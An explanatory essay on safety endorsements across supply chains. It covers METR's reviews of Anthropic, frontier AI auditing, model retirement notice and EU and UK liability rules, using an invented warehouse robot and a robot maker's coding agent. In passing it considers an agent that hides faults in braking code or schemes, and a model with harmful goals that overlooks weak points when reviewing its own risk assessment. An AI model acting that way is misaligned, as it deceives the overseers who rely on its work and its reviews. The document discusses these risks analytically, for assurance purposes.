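Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of 20 October or removed any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions. For the November reports, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

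According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

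| | Review of DeepMind's case | METR, 20 October 2026 | METR, 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Mainly published documents | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the risk report, other internal data and staff interviews |
| Effort | Six people, about four person-months | "Relatively lightweight" | Four researchers over 11 weeks |
| Developer's influence on the text | A chance to comment on a draft | Could veto or redact, but did neither | Redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration |

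DeepMind's reviewers could publish their reasoning for anyone to check, but they had to guess at much of the system. METR saw the internal data, but its readers have to trust much of what it says. KSL reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In the warehouse robot example, DeepMind's reviewers are like an assessor who has only vendor A's published safety manual, while METR is like one who has watched the recordings of missed people but cannot describe them to the integrator.

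Neither the October review nor the November reports came under the new terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on their review before the announcement, and McCandlish described the November work as separate from the new arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the withheld information. Evaluators at the lowest of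 Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish.

Anthropic holds that an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, although AI companies have given it free use of their models, according to KSL. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that such access remains at the companies' discretion, which falls far short of the independence of bank examiners. A reviewer that depends on a company for future access has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's published disagreements suggest that it has not done this much so far, but a customer cannot count on every reviewer to behave the same way.

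### Does a product audit need an audit of the model inside it?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such reviews a regular practice. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also judge the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards.

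Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches best practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. Auditors at that level would see more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues considered the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

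Several of their safeguards would reduce a reviewer's dependence on the company. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body, modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If the public report had to be shortened for secrecy, the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full version.

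Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, so they might benefit from a rule that every developer needs an auditor. This is a reason to take seriously their own warning that auditing could turn into box-ticking, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. An auditor of a finished product can make a similar mistake by not examining the model inside it. For example, an auditor of RobotCorp, the imaginary robot maker that wants to use a coding agent, can inspect the company's code reviews and its limits on the agent's access. But if RobotCorp's argument also depends on how often the agent hides a fault, and nobody outside the agent's developer has checked that figure, the auditor is taking the developer's word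 for it.

An audit of the product is therefore fully credible only if somebody has also audited the upstream model, at least where the safety argument relies on the model's behaviour. Some arguments rely instead on protections that work however the model behaves. For example, if a separate circuit stops the robot whenever a person comes within 2 metres, and the agent cannot alter that circuit, the auditor can assess it without knowing anything about the model's training. RobotCorp could reduce its need for an upstream audit by relying more on such protections.

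### Can language models review a safety argument?

A language model can read 500 pages in minutes, so integrators may be tempted to give it some of this work. Yu and colleagues tested four models on assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, each covering a type of problem and a possible remedy, and used these to write the models' instructions. They measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were.

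Most of the models reviewed the cases fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to help an author, and Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. All four models are now far behind the best current ones, which may well do better.

The three measures describe the quality of a review, but an integrator also needs to know how many serious faults the reviewer overlooks. It could test this by planting errors in a copy of the robot's argument. For example, it could change vendor A's minimum lighting from 200 lux to 100 in one contract, or delete the claim that the detectors seldom miss the same person. It would then count how many errors the model finds and how many false alarms it raises. The deleted claim is harder to catch because the reviewer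 has to notice that something is missing.

Developers have also begun using their own models as reviewers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may catch contradictions that staff missed, but the company is still reviewing its own work, and Claude is also the subject of the assessment. A model that did have harmful goals might have a reason to overlook weak points in an argument that it had none. An independent assessor could use another developer's model to compare every contract with the conditions of use on both sides, and spend the time saved checking the padded suits in the warehouse.

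## What happens to an endorsement when a vendor changes its part?

A reviewer judges an argument as it stands on a particular day. If Vendor A later fixes a bug, retrains its model or changes the camera, its endorsement may no longer describe the product on the robot. On the Cambrian line, the assessor relied on a review of a French design that Ansaldo later changed without telling anyone in Wales.

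An endorsement should therefore name the version it covers, as vendor A's statement does for release 4.2. It should also name the configuration, meaning the settings and equipment that affect the result. Suppose the vision system reports a person only when its confidence score is at least 60%. If an engineer raises this threshold to 80% to stop the robot braking for shadows, the system will miss more people, although the release number stays the same.

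The endorsement also needs an end date, so that somebody has to review it again even when nobody has announced a change. Lamps fade, for example, and people in the aisles in December may dress differently from those in vendor A's recordings.

### How much has to be checked again?

Vendor A should give notice before a new release reaches any robot. The notice should describe changes to the guarantee, the conditions of use and the known failure modes, since a new version number says nothing about these. The integrator then goes to each argument contract that uses vendor A's claims and asks three questions:

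1. Is the new guarantee strong enough for the claim it supports?
2. Does somebody make every condition true, including any new ones?
3. Does any other claim rest on tests of the old release?

If the contract still holds, vendor A only has to endorse its claim for the new release. Otherwise the integrator traces which other claims depend on the broken one, and the parties re-endorse those.

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, which replaced Kelly's contract tables with small arguments, calls this approach "incremental certification". Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues explain why the companies wanted it in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*. For all but the most trivial changes, the cost of recertifying a system depended on the size of the whole system rather than of the change. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification.

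The group wanted small changes to cost little, so after a change, engineers identify the guarantees and underlying assumptions it affects and recertify only those. The companies also try to predict changes, such as those caused by obsolete hardware or new requests from aircrew, and draw module boundaries so that each change affects as few modules as possible.

How much of a safety argument a change affects also depends on where the argument covers interactions between components. Hawkins, Bates and McDermid, in *Developing Successful Modular Arguments for Object Oriented Systems*, compared three ways of organising a safety argument for software. In a single undivided argument, a change could affect any part. If each component's module covered its own interactions, adding a component could reopen many modules. They preferred a separate module for all the interactions, because a new component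 would mainly affect that one. By the same reasoning, an integrator that added a third sensor to the robot would mostly have to revise its module on how the sensors fail together. The paper's comparison was qualitative and did not measure the work saved.

The avionics group did not measure any savings either. Its trial, run in parallel with the conventional safety case, showed that engineers could divide a real safety case. But the trial did not include certifying a change, and the process for doing so was still under development. Fenn and colleagues only assert that the cost is lower. They also point out that dividing the case takes extra analysis at the start, and that later savings on a small system may never make up for it.

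### RobotCorp's three-month window

RobotCorp's team made a three-month safety claim for a particular model version, set of permissions and "scaffold", the software that connects the model to its tools. If the version, permissions or scaffold changed, RobotCorp would repeat its evaluation. Until the updated agent passed, it could propose code but not merge it into the product. Barrett and colleagues compare this with the duties that ISO 26262 and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, impose when somebody modifies a system.

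The claim covers updates to the agent during the three months, so RobotCorp has to keep it true as the agent changes. Engineers can keep using the agent during the evaluation because it is still allowed to propose code. One weakness of this rule is that an engineer who merges a proposal is relying on a review process that RobotCorp has not yet tested against the updated agent. The rule is also untried, since the team listed the revalidation results as evidence still to be gathered.

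### What notice do model vendors give?

A robot can keep running release 4.2 after vendor A stops selling it, but most customers of frontier models use them over the internet, so they lose a model when the developer switches it off. OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*) and Google (*Gemini deprecations*) set out how much warning customers can expect.

| Developer | Minimum notice before retirement | Exceptions |
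|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models | 3 months for specialised variants, including some coding models; as little as 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Some cloud partners set their own dates |
| Google | None stated for stable models, though it promises advance notice | 2 weeks for previews |

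Anthropic's 60 days' notice is shorter than RobotCorp's window. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. A company that had endorsed a three-month claim about that model on 22 November would lose the model a month before the claim ran out. It would have 60 days to validate a replacement, but RobotCorp's team had no evidence for its controls after 12 weeks. Anthropic does publish the earliest possible retirement date for each model, so a customer can choose one with more time left. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, will not retire before 9 November 2027.

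In June, Google gave 16 October 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in DeepMind's safety case. In September, it instead restricted the 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them, and promised to keep the models available to those customers until further notice. RobotCorp could have kept using Gemini 2.5 Pro under this policy, but a competitor that had never used the 2.5 models could not have adopted it. Preview models are riskier to build on. For example, Google shut down a preview of a robotics model on 30 April 2026, 16 days after releasing its replacement.

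A model can also change while the customer's software stays the same. Google offers names containing "latest" that always point to the newest release, and emails customers two weeks before each switch. On Google's cloud platform, some names move automatically to the newest stable version, according to Google's *model versions*. An integrator that endorses a claim about "the latest model" is vouching for future releases, so it should name a fixed version instead. Even a fixed version may still change, because Google says only that stable models "usually don't change".

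In October 2026 Anthropic released a version of its programming interface that rejects three settings customers had used to control how varied a model's answers are. An integrator that had tested its agent with those settings would have to retest it before switching to the new interface, even if the model stayed the same.

All three developers recommend replacements for retiring models, but a recommendation is not evidence that the new model is equally safe for a particular job. OpenAI advises customers to compare the two models' outputs, speed and cost on typical requests. RobotCorp would also need to compare how often each model hides a fault in braking code.

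### Could software do the re-checking?

OpenAI lets customers' software look up a model's shutdown date, so an integrator could arrange an automatic warning. Checking the safety argument itself is harder if it is a long document written for people. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the Object Management Group, defines a common structure for arguments that software can read. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) describes a package for each system that stores its arguments, defined terms and evidence separately. When engineers combine two systems, they integrate the packages into an overall case.

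The EU-funded DEIS project wanted suppliers to exchange such packages. Armengaud, Macher and colleagues (2017), in *DEIS*, propose a "Digital Dependability Identity" for each component, a machine-readable assurance case that the supplier issues with the component and maintains throughout the component's life. A manufacturer would use software to help build its own case from these identities and to predict whether a changed component would still fit each of its products.

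For the warehouse robot, software could check that the installed release is the one vendor A endorsed and that the end date has not passed. It could also compare each guaranteed figure with the figure the integrator needs, and list every claim that depends on a test of the old release.

Researchers have built parts of this. Armengaud and colleagues describe four planned industrial uses, including one to exchange safety information between trackside and on-board rail equipment, but they had no results yet. *Development Framework for Longitudinal Automated Driving Functions with Off-board Information Integration* (2019) shows part of an identity for a cloud-based steering service, written so that software can compare demands with guarantees. The ACME tool, described in *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020), links a safety case to individual elements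 of an engineering design and analyses what a change affects. But *ACCESS* (2024) notes that no approach or tool had yet produced the complete model-based cases that SACM provides the concepts for.

Even a complete tool would compare only what the parties have written. Suppose vendor A retrains its model and copies "at most 1 miss in 1,000" into the file for the new release without repeating the tests. The guarantee still matches the integrator's need, so the tool accepts it, even if the new release misses 1 person in 300. Somebody has to test the new release to find its actual miss rate.

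### Who can withdraw an endorsement?

Whoever endorsed a claim should be able to withdraw the endorsement, and should be required to if they learn that the claim is false. Vendor A should not need the integrator's permission to withdraw, because an integrator with robots to deliver may be reluctant to give it. The integrator and the operator cannot withdraw vendor A's endorsement, but each can stop accepting the claim. An assessor who finds a mistake in an earlier report should withdraw the report and tell the operator's site director directly.

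A vendor could withdraw its endorsement of a sound release just to sell an upgrade. Each withdrawal should state whether the vendor has found a fault or is ending support. The commercial contract can also require the vendor to keep endorsing a release for a minimum period unless it finds a fault.

The parties should keep the withdrawn endorsement on file so that later readers can see what earlier decisions relied on. RobotCorp's team, for example, inherited DeepMind's assumption that oversight would work as well on an AI as on human staff. The team withdrew the assumption because no measurement could test it, but left it in the safety case, marked as withdrawn.

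Withdrawing an endorsement does not undo the effects of the part. If RobotCorp confirmed that its agent was scheming, it would suspend the agent. It would also remove the agent's work since the last verified version from all software builds until engineers had rechecked it. Robots already sold would still contain the agent's code. RobotCorp would audit that code and recall products if necessary, but Barrett and colleagues accept that some harmful code could get past both the audit and the robots' physical safeguards.

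When an endorsement lapses, the operator must stop relying on the claim. It should identify the affected robots, tell the integrator, save the logs, and switch to a way of working that the remaining claims support. If no such way of working exists, it has to stop the robots. The parties should agree on the fallback in advance, because they are unlikely to design a good one while deliveries are waiting.

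### A lapse in the warehouse

In an invented example, vendor A announces on 1 March that it will stop endorsing release 4.2 on 1 June. It has found no fault in the release but no longer wants to maintain it. Release 4.3 missed 20 people in 60,000 new encounters, so vendor A endorses a stricter limit of 1 miss in 2,000. But the new release needs at least 250 lux, and the aisles get 240.

The integrator goes through the eight claims in the endorsement table.

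| Claim | New endorsement needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vision system's miss rate | Yes | The release, the limit and the lighting condition have changed |
| 2. Lidar's miss rate | No | Vendor B's product is the same |
| 3. Braking when the lidar picture freezes | No | A quick test shows that release 4.3 does not slow the monitoring software |
| 4. Stopping distance | No | The brakes, loads and speed are the same |
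| 5. Lidar's misses among people the vision system misses | Yes | The staged scenes came from people whom release 4.2 missed |
| 6. Site conditions | Yes, for lighting | The aisles are too dark for release 4.3 |
| 7. Joint search for hazards | Yes | Release 4.3 may fail in new ways |
| 8. Overall risk | Yes | It depends on all the other claims |

One change to one component affects five of the eight claims, but the integrator does not have to repeat the braking trials and vendor B does not have to repeat its own tests.

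Release 4.3 is a better product, but it invalidates claim 5. Many of the people it newly detects are people the lidar would have detected anyway, so the lidar misses a larger share of those who remain. In 300 staged scenes that defeat release 4.3, the lidar misses one person. The integrator can now be 95% confident only that the lidar misses at most about 1.6% of such people, instead of 1%. With vendor A's old limit of 1 in 1,000, both sensors could miss the same person 1.6 times in 100,000, which is more than the integrator promised. With the new limit, the rate is at most:

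0.0005 × 0.016 = 0.000008

This is 0.8 in 100,000, so the integrator can keep its promise if it changes the figure in claim 5 to 1.6%.

The operator orders brighter lamps, but they arrive late. On 1 June the robots work as they did the day before, and the site director sees little reason to stop them. Since nobody has found a fault, the operator asks vendor A to extend its endorsement of release 4.2 by a month. Vendor A refuses, because its engineers no longer follow up fault reports on that release.

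The operator cannot use release 4.3 at 240 lux. The lidar alone may miss 1 person in 1,000, which is 100 times the rate promised for both sensors. The operator therefore switches to the agreed fallback and runs the robots only at night, behind locked gates, with nobody in the aisles. The operator endorses the claim that the gates keep people out, and the integrator accepts it.

On 19 June electricians fit the new lamps, and the operator measures 270 lux. The integrator installs release 4.3, the parties sign the five affected claims, and the site director authorises daytime running again. The new endorsements last for a year. By then the lamps will be dimmer, and the operator will have to measure the light again.

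## Who is accountable when a vendor's part contributes to harm?

On 19 June the parties re-signed the affected claims, and the warehouse robots went back to daytime work. Suppose that in August a robot strikes a worker who is carrying a mirrored panel for a shop display. The camera captures a reflection of the empty aisle, and the panel deflects the lidar's light away from the sensor, so neither detector reports a person.

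An investigation finds that vendor A had recorded this failure before. Its tests of release 4.3 produced 35 misses in 60,000 encounters, but a sales manager deleted 15 of them, all involving mirrored panels. The head of product safety, who did not know about the deletion, saw only 20 misses and endorsed a limit of 1 in 2,000. The full results give a miss rate of about 1 in 1,700. Nobody told the integrator about mirrored panels, so it never tested the lidar with one. Its claim that the lidar catches most of the people the camera misses was therefore also unsound.

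"Accountable" has at least four meanings here, and they point to different people.

| Meaning | What it involves | Who it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Having endorsed a claim | Explaining the evidence, and correcting or withdrawing the claim | Vendor A's head of product safety, for the camera's miss rate; the integrator, for the claim about both detectors |
| Having a legal duty | Doing what the law requires, even if somebody else caused the harm | The operator, which has to keep its staff safe; the integrator, which has to correct a dangerous product |
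| Paying compensation | Making good the worker's losses | Probably the integrator or its insurer, at least at first |
| Being morally to blame | Having acted wrongly | The sales manager |

The head of product safety made an honest mistake but still has to withdraw the figure and warn other customers. The operator may have done nothing wrong, yet it has to stop the robots. If vendor A had never tested a mirrored panel, perhaps nobody would be to blame, but the worker would still have medical bills and lost wages.

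Confusing these meanings causes trouble in negotiations. An integrator may ask vendor A to endorse a miss rate, meaning that vendor A should vouch for its tests, while vendor A's lawyers interpret this as a request to pay for every accident.

### Britain's single answerable company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company answer for how a self-driving vehicle drives. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", according to Carrilho on the site Net Zero Compare. Vehicles with nobody in charge on board also need a licensed operator.

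If a car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat did not choose to run it, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 generally protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* describes the authorised entity, such as the manufacturer, as primarily responsible. The entity answers mainly to the regulator, which can order it to fix a problem, fine it or suspend the authorisation. The person in the seat keeps duties unrelated to driving, such as having insurance.

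Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) notes that compensation follows a separate route under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which is already in force. The car's insurer pays the injured person, so a pedestrian does not have to find out whether the camera or the braking software failed. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the maker of a faulty sensor.

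A similar law for warehouses would probably make the integrator the authorised entity. The worker and the regulator would know whom to approach, but the integrator would still depend on vendor A for test results. The 2024 Act does not separately authorise the maker of a car's camera, so the authorised entity has to obtain the camera's test results by contract. A sales manager who deleted 15 misses from those results could deceive the authorised entity as easily as the integrator.

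Nobody yet knows how well the arrangement works. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to put the Act into effect in 2027, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects the authorisation regime in the second half of that year. A consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services has applied since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

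### The EU AI Act divides duties by role

The EU's AI Act gives companies different duties depending on their role in the supply chain. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority. The developer of a general-purpose model has separate duties, chiefly to document the model.

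Most of the Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. The provider must show that the tool complies with the Act. A bank that deploys it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the authorities and either the provider or the distributor.

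Article 25 deals with companies that change roles. A bank can become a provider without writing any software.

| What the bank does | Provider of the high-risk system | What the supplier owes the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a vendor's recruitment tool as instructed | Vendor | Instructions for use |
| Puts its own name on the tool | Bank, though a contract may allocate the duties differently | Documents, known failure modes and access for testing, where relevant |
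| Substantially modifies the tool | Bank | The same |
| Turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants | Bank | The same, unless the supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk uses |
| Builds its own tool on a model it has bought | Bank | Whatever information, access and help their written agreement specifies |

In the three cases where the bank takes over an existing system, the original company stops being the provider of that system. It still has to help the bank comply, but it can protect its trade secrets.

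The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) spelled out this help and made breaches of Article 25's duties to cooperate and to sign written agreements punishable. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

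The rule on written agreements has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk uses. A developer that sells a model for use in a recruitment tool therefore still has to agree in writing what it will provide, and it may prefer not to make the sale. The rule exempts free, open-source components other than general-purpose models.

These duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

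Article 25 probably doesn't apply to the warehouse robot, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply directly. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. These must reflect the Act's provisions on risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, among others, but need not reflect Article 25. Unless the Commission includes it anyway, the integrator will need a contract that obliges vendor A to disclose failures like those with mirrored panels.

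Even where Article 25 applies, clear roles may not be enough, because a developer can disclose only the failures it knows about. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the gaps in knowledge between model providers, system providers and deployers. They call the broader difficulty the "many hands problem" and conclude that disclosure duties do not adequately solve it.

### Who pays the injured worker?

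*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) governs compensation for harm from defective products. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive treats software as a product and covers makers of components, including intangible components.

If the integrator sold the robot after these rules began to apply, the worker could claim against the integrator for a defect in the whole robot or in any component the integrator had built into it. The worker could also claim against vendor A if its vision system was defective and made the robot defective. When both are liable, either may have to pay the full amount. If a court awards €600,000 and the integrator pays it, the integrator can try to recover some or all of the money from vendor A, but bears the loss if vendor A is bankrupt.

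Vendor A has a defence if it can show that the defect came from the robot's design or from the integrator's instructions. If Vendor A had listed mirrored panels among its camera's known failure modes and the integrator had ignored the warning, it could argue that the camera was suitable for the stated conditions and that the fault lay in the robot. Precise conditions of use protect an honest vendor as well as informing its customer. The sales manager's deletion would make this defence much harder to sustain.

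The directive does not make the operator liable just for using the robot, though national employment or negligence law may. The integrator cannot reduce what it owes the worker by showing that the operator also made a mistake. If the robot also wrecks the operator's forklift, the directive does not cover that damage, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes.

Vendor A cannot end its liability just by ending its endorsement. Manufacturers are normally not liable for a defect that arose after the sale. They lose that defence if the defect was caused by software, or a lack of updates needed for safety, and the cause was within their control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. If a dangerous fault appeared in release 4.2 after vendor A had stopped endorsing it, vendor A might still be liable. The existence of a better release 4.3 would not by itself make 4.2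 defective.

A worker will rarely have the test records. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume the product defective if the defendant does not comply. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will also be able to order disclosure from suppliers that nobody has sued, so a worker who sued only the integrator could ask for vendor A's records. But such a supplier can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the court will not presume the product defective if the supplier fails to disclose evidence.

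The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that many states were behind in August.

| Progress in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law complete | 3 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12 |
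| First steps taken | 7 |
| No known public progress | 5 (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) |

Germany had only a draft then, and published its law on 27 October. If a country misses the deadline, an injured worker generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

### What can a contract change?

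Under the directive, a contract cannot limit what a company owes the injured worker. But vendor A and the integrator can largely decide between themselves who bears the loss. Their contract may contain a warranty (a promise that something is true) or an indemnity (a promise to cover the other party's losses). It may also disclaim any promise about safety, even if vendor A's safety statement gives a precise miss rate. The wording in this table is invented.

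| Term | Wording that undermines vendor A's endorsement | Wording that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | "The software is supplied as is" | "The safety statement for release 4.3 is accurate on delivery" |
| Indemnity | Covers only disputes over patents and copyright | Also covers injury claims that result from a false safety statement |
| Limit on liability | One year's fees, whatever the cause | A higher limit for honest mistakes and none for concealment |
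| Audit right | None | The integrator's assessor may inspect the original test records |

The audit right might have prevented the August accident. An assessor who compared the original records with the results in vendor A's statement could have noticed that 15 misses had disappeared.

AI developers' standard terms can be much closer to the weak wording. Under its Commercial Terms of Service, effective June 2025, Anthropic provides its services and their outputs "as is". It agrees to defend customers against claims that their paid use infringes intellectual property, but makes no such promise about physical injuries. With some exceptions, each side's liability is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

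Suppose RobotCorp, the imaginary robot maker, paid $200,000 a year on these terms and a fault in the service cost it $3 million. Even if it proved a breach, it would normally recover at most $200,000, about 7% of its loss. A system card might help RobotCorp choose a model, but under such terms it probably couldn't recover much for an error in the card.

A developer has reasons for these limits. It may have thousands of business customers, and it cannot easily price the risk that one of them will use a cheap service to write braking code. But before RobotCorp relies on the developer's figures, it should know that it will bear most of the loss.

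The new liability rules also let an integrator agree in advance not to recover compensation from a small software company whose defective software it has built into a product. A start-up with five employees could then endorse its software without the risk that a large integrator's claim would bankrupt it. The injured person could still sue the start-up directly, and the integrator would have more reason to test the software or insure against its failure.

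Reed Smith advises companies to review how their supplier contracts handle indemnities, recourse and software updates, and whether the contracts give them access to information needed to defend a claim. Access to information is easy to neglect, but an integrator may need vendor A's records years after the sale, when the two companies are on opposite sides of a lawsuit.

### Why do developers look elsewhere for responsibility?

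In their 2023 study *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities about guidelines that tell engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often felt they had neither the power nor the responsibility to answer the guidelines' questions.

Widder and Nafus trace gaps in accountability partly to modular development. Engineers build AI systems from existing software that has passed through many hands, so the maker of a general-purpose component can regard harm as a matter for whoever applies it, while that person can assume the maker has already dealt with the problem. Companies also left some of the work of addressing harm to low-status staff.

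The interviews show how engineers explain their work, but 27 people cannot show how common these attitudes are. The pattern resembles the frozen lidar picture, where vendor B and the integrator each assumed that the other would raise the alarm. Widder and Nafus recommend that engineers start from their own position in the chain and consider what they owe to the people they are connected with. They do not ask every engineer to foresee every use. An engineer at vendor A, for example, might tell the integrator about mirrored panels without assessing the whole warehouse.

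*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, describes how the structure of the industry makes this harder. When a system depends on several companies linked by flows of data, each company can see only a limited distance along the chain, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". For example, a robot maker may know which company supplies its language model, but not which company supplied the data that trained it.

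*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work and gives three reasons why a company using AI may not know about a risk. A supplier may have kept the risk confidential. The supplier may not know that it created the risk. Or the risk may come from how several companies' products interact, and appear only in use. Better disclosure helps most with the first, and testing the assembled system helps with the last.

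### One responsible party, or whoever had control?

If one party is responsible, an injured worker doesn't have to identify the component that failed. Supporters of a single owner point out that this also gives the responsible party a strong reason to look for claims missing from the safety argument. That party can then recover money from its suppliers if its contracts allow it, but a small robot maker can seldom insist on such terms.

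Reed and colleagues object that no company in an AI supply chain has complete information, so putting every duty on one company makes it liable for things it cannot know about or control. They cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that holding a party accountable makes sense only if it has both knowledge and control. In the August accident, a larger fine for the integrator would not have restored the 15 missing recordings.

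However, matching responsibility to control requires establishing who controlled the cause. Neumann and Singh explain that as components modify one another's effects, the combined result becomes difficult to trace to any one of them. Suppose both detectors miss a worker in dark clothing, though each meets its specification. Vendor A controlled only the camera and vendor B only the lidar, so each could reasonably deny causing the accident. The worker should not have to wait for them to settle the argument.

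Reed and colleagues propose that the company using the AI should remain primarily responsible, but that regulators should also consider the responsibility of developers and integrators, based on what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, a large supplier of AI, helped fund their research, but they do not argue against regulating suppliers.

Separating compensation from legal duties resolves much of the disagreement. An injured person needs one party that will pay promptly, whether or not it is to blame. Duties to test and disclose should fall on whoever can perform them, so the law should require vendor A to report its camera's failures, the operator to check the aisles, and the integrator to test both detectors together.

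Courts have not settled on one approach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for them. In the same year, a US court considered a claim that Workday, which supplied an AI tool for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The court let the claim proceed without deciding whether it was right. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, directly targets a model developer, alleging that it tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

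### Does liability make vendors endorse less?

Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for companies that deploy AI agents could discourage deployment if the companies cannot practically manage or insure the risk. The same concern applies to vendors' endorsements. Suppose vendor A makes a €400 profit on each vision system, and 1 system in 2,000 leads to a claim of €1 million. The expected cost of claims is €500 per system, which exceeds the profit. If vendor A could avoid that cost by not signing a safety statement, it would have a good reason to refuse.

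Under the new EU rules, refusing to endorse its part of the safety argument would not remove vendor A's liability to an injured person. Endorsement does not affect whether a camera is defective, and a vendor that never stated its conditions of use may find it harder to blame the robot's design. The objection is stronger for claims between companies. If the integrator can recover every loss that follows from an inaccurate miss rate, vendor A's lawyers may advise it to promise as little as possible. A moderate, insured limit on liability for honest mistakes would make vendor A more willing to sign.

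Fear of liability might also discourage a vendor from looking for failures, since a court could later demand the results. The directive reduces this risk because a manufacturer can plead that a defect was undiscoverable only if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed it. A vendor that simply chose not to test cannot use this defence. Finland does not allow the defence, according to Reed Smith.

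Vendor B refused to endorse an alarm for a frozen picture, so the integrator built its own monitor, but it had no such warning about mirrored panels because vendor A gave it a false figure. A contract should therefore penalise concealment far more heavily than an honest mistake, and should not penalise a vendor for declining to endorse a claim it cannot support.
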